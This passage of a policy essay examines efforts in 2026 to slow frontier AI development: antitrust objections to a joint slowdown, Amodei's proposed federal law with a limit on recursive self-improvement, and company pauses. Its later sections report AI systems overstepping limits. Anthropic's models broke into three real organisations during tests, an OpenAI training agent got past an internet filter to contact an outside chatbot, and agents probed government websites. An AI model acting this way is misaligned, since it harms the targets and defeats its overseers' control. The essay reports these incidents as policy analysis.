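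Federal officials gave them little encouragement. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, had said that he was open to "creative solutions" but would still pursue unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In August the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases, which worry Amodei, as a sign of health (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). On 15 September Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

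By 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported the administration's reply, which accused the companies of building defences against smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company would profit from an agreement that stopped rivals from overtaking it. Amodei's narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" is easier to defend than a general licence to coordinate, and the companies seem to have weakened the case for it by asking for the broader exemption.

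### A law in place of an agreement

A law that limits every company avoids the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying the government, not making an agreement with one another. Amodei had written in September that regulation was the best way to pace the industry, since it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". On 30 November he outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess the risks before each big training run and to admit embedded evaluators. The government or licensed testers could block a release. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm.

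The most unusual part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI. A new frontier model could not work on its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow at most 4 rounds of improvement a year, and a 60-day wait at most 6. The limit would hardly affect a company that needs a year for each generation, but it would matter if the rounds became very short, which is when Amodei fears that people would lose control.

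Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait between rounds, which would allow 26 rounds a year. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* links investor pressure to the gap between this wait and the stricter limit Anthropic would accept if it applied to every company. The trap description would lead us to expect this gap, because a company acting alone does only a little of what it would do if its competitors had to do the same. But a company that wanted credit for a limit without being constrained by it would also choose a wait like this, since 14 days adds little delay while each model still takes months.

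Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The extra time helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

Six weeks is a short delay in light of METR's finding. If a company advances at twice its old speed for 46 weeks and stops for the other 6, it still makes almost 1.8 times as much progress as it used to make in a year. This calculation overstates the effect of the delay, since other research continues in the meantime. In Amodei's favour, he thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could erase a large part of a lead.

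Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic had reported a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where it said the purpose was to protect the model from theft. The two explanations are compatible, since both included better security as part of the purpose. But a delay that the company needed anyway is weak evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. The delay was at least probably real, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus.

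Mowshowitz liked much of the proposed law but doubted that it would have much effect. Leading companies already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless somebody can act on the results. He thinks a determined company could still write a misleading risk report. He also discussed a question from another blogger, Scott Alexander, who had asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone, including China. Amodei says that a pause is infeasible because authoritarian states would get there first, and undesirable because AI has great benefits and he believes people can build it safely. If he would want the binding pause, he is in the trap he describes, but if he would not, competition is only one of his reasons for continuing and even a perfect agreement would not make him stop.

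Amodei's position is clearer on slowing than on stopping, since he is asking for a limit that would bind Anthropic for longer than the company binds itself. The proposal therefore does better on the lobbying test than most of the industry's earlier conduct. It is still an outline, and Congress has no bill to vote on. Mowshowitz notes that the essay does endorse three existing bills, all meant to hold back China.

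Other companies did not follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which also reports that Zuckerberg wanted companies to police themselves without "a cartel". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he has no business running Anthropic. This does not address Amodei's defence that worse companies would take Anthropic's place. A fairer complaint is that his law would bind only American companies while Chinese developers continue to release strong models.

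### Restraint that followed accidents

Security concerns prompted several pauses in 2026, which had little to do with anyone's essay. In August OpenAI paused some of its latest models' reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. It was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

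On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter that should have kept it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Eight days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests.

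None of these companies waited for a rival to pause too. They judged their own systems unsafe to continue with, which is the case in the earlier model where restraint is best whatever others do. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security, though he rejected the call for a joint slowdown. So both companies that describe the trap and companies that don't have paused on their own. This weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone, at least when the slowdown lasts a few weeks and the company has a frightening reason for it.

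The table sorts the year's main steps by how far an outsider could rely on them. Unilateral steps are those a company took and reported on its own. Verified steps are those outsiders can check from inside the company.

| Date | Step | Kind | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employee statement | Talk | Fear of faster AI progress and competitive pressure |
| August | Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unilateral act | Accidents |
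| 12–13 September | Support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Talk | Amodei's essay |
| 20–28 September | OpenAI's further pause and shelved release | Unilateral act | Accidents and failed tests |
| 25 September | US–China channel | Agreement to talk | Trump–Xi summit, after the summer's incidents |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | Both accidents and public calls for safety |
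| October | METR inside Anthropic | Verified act, with limits | Amodei's essay |
| 16 November | Four assessors at OpenAI | Partly verified act | Altman's pledge and the Accord |
| 30 November | Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay | Unilateral act | Amodei's case for pacing, and security work |

The table lists no binding agreement. The step involving evaluators is the only verified one, and more than any other it resulted from people describing the trap and proposing something specific. The steps that stopped training already under way followed accidents. Anthropic's training delay falls between these two groups, because Amodei presents it as pacing but the company also needed the time for security.

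Anthropic cited a collective-action problem in February when it dropped its pledge to pause, and its June suggestion of a global mechanism brought no commitment from a rival. In September it described the problem again and added a promise that others could copy, which OpenAI did. The promise could explain the different response, but so could the Hugging Face attack, since the earlier descriptions of the trap had no serious accident behind them. The two causes cannot be separated cleanly because Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for writing.

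The accident has also led to the strongest outside pressure so far. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the state wins, a court could impose limits on OpenAI without its rivals having to accept them first.
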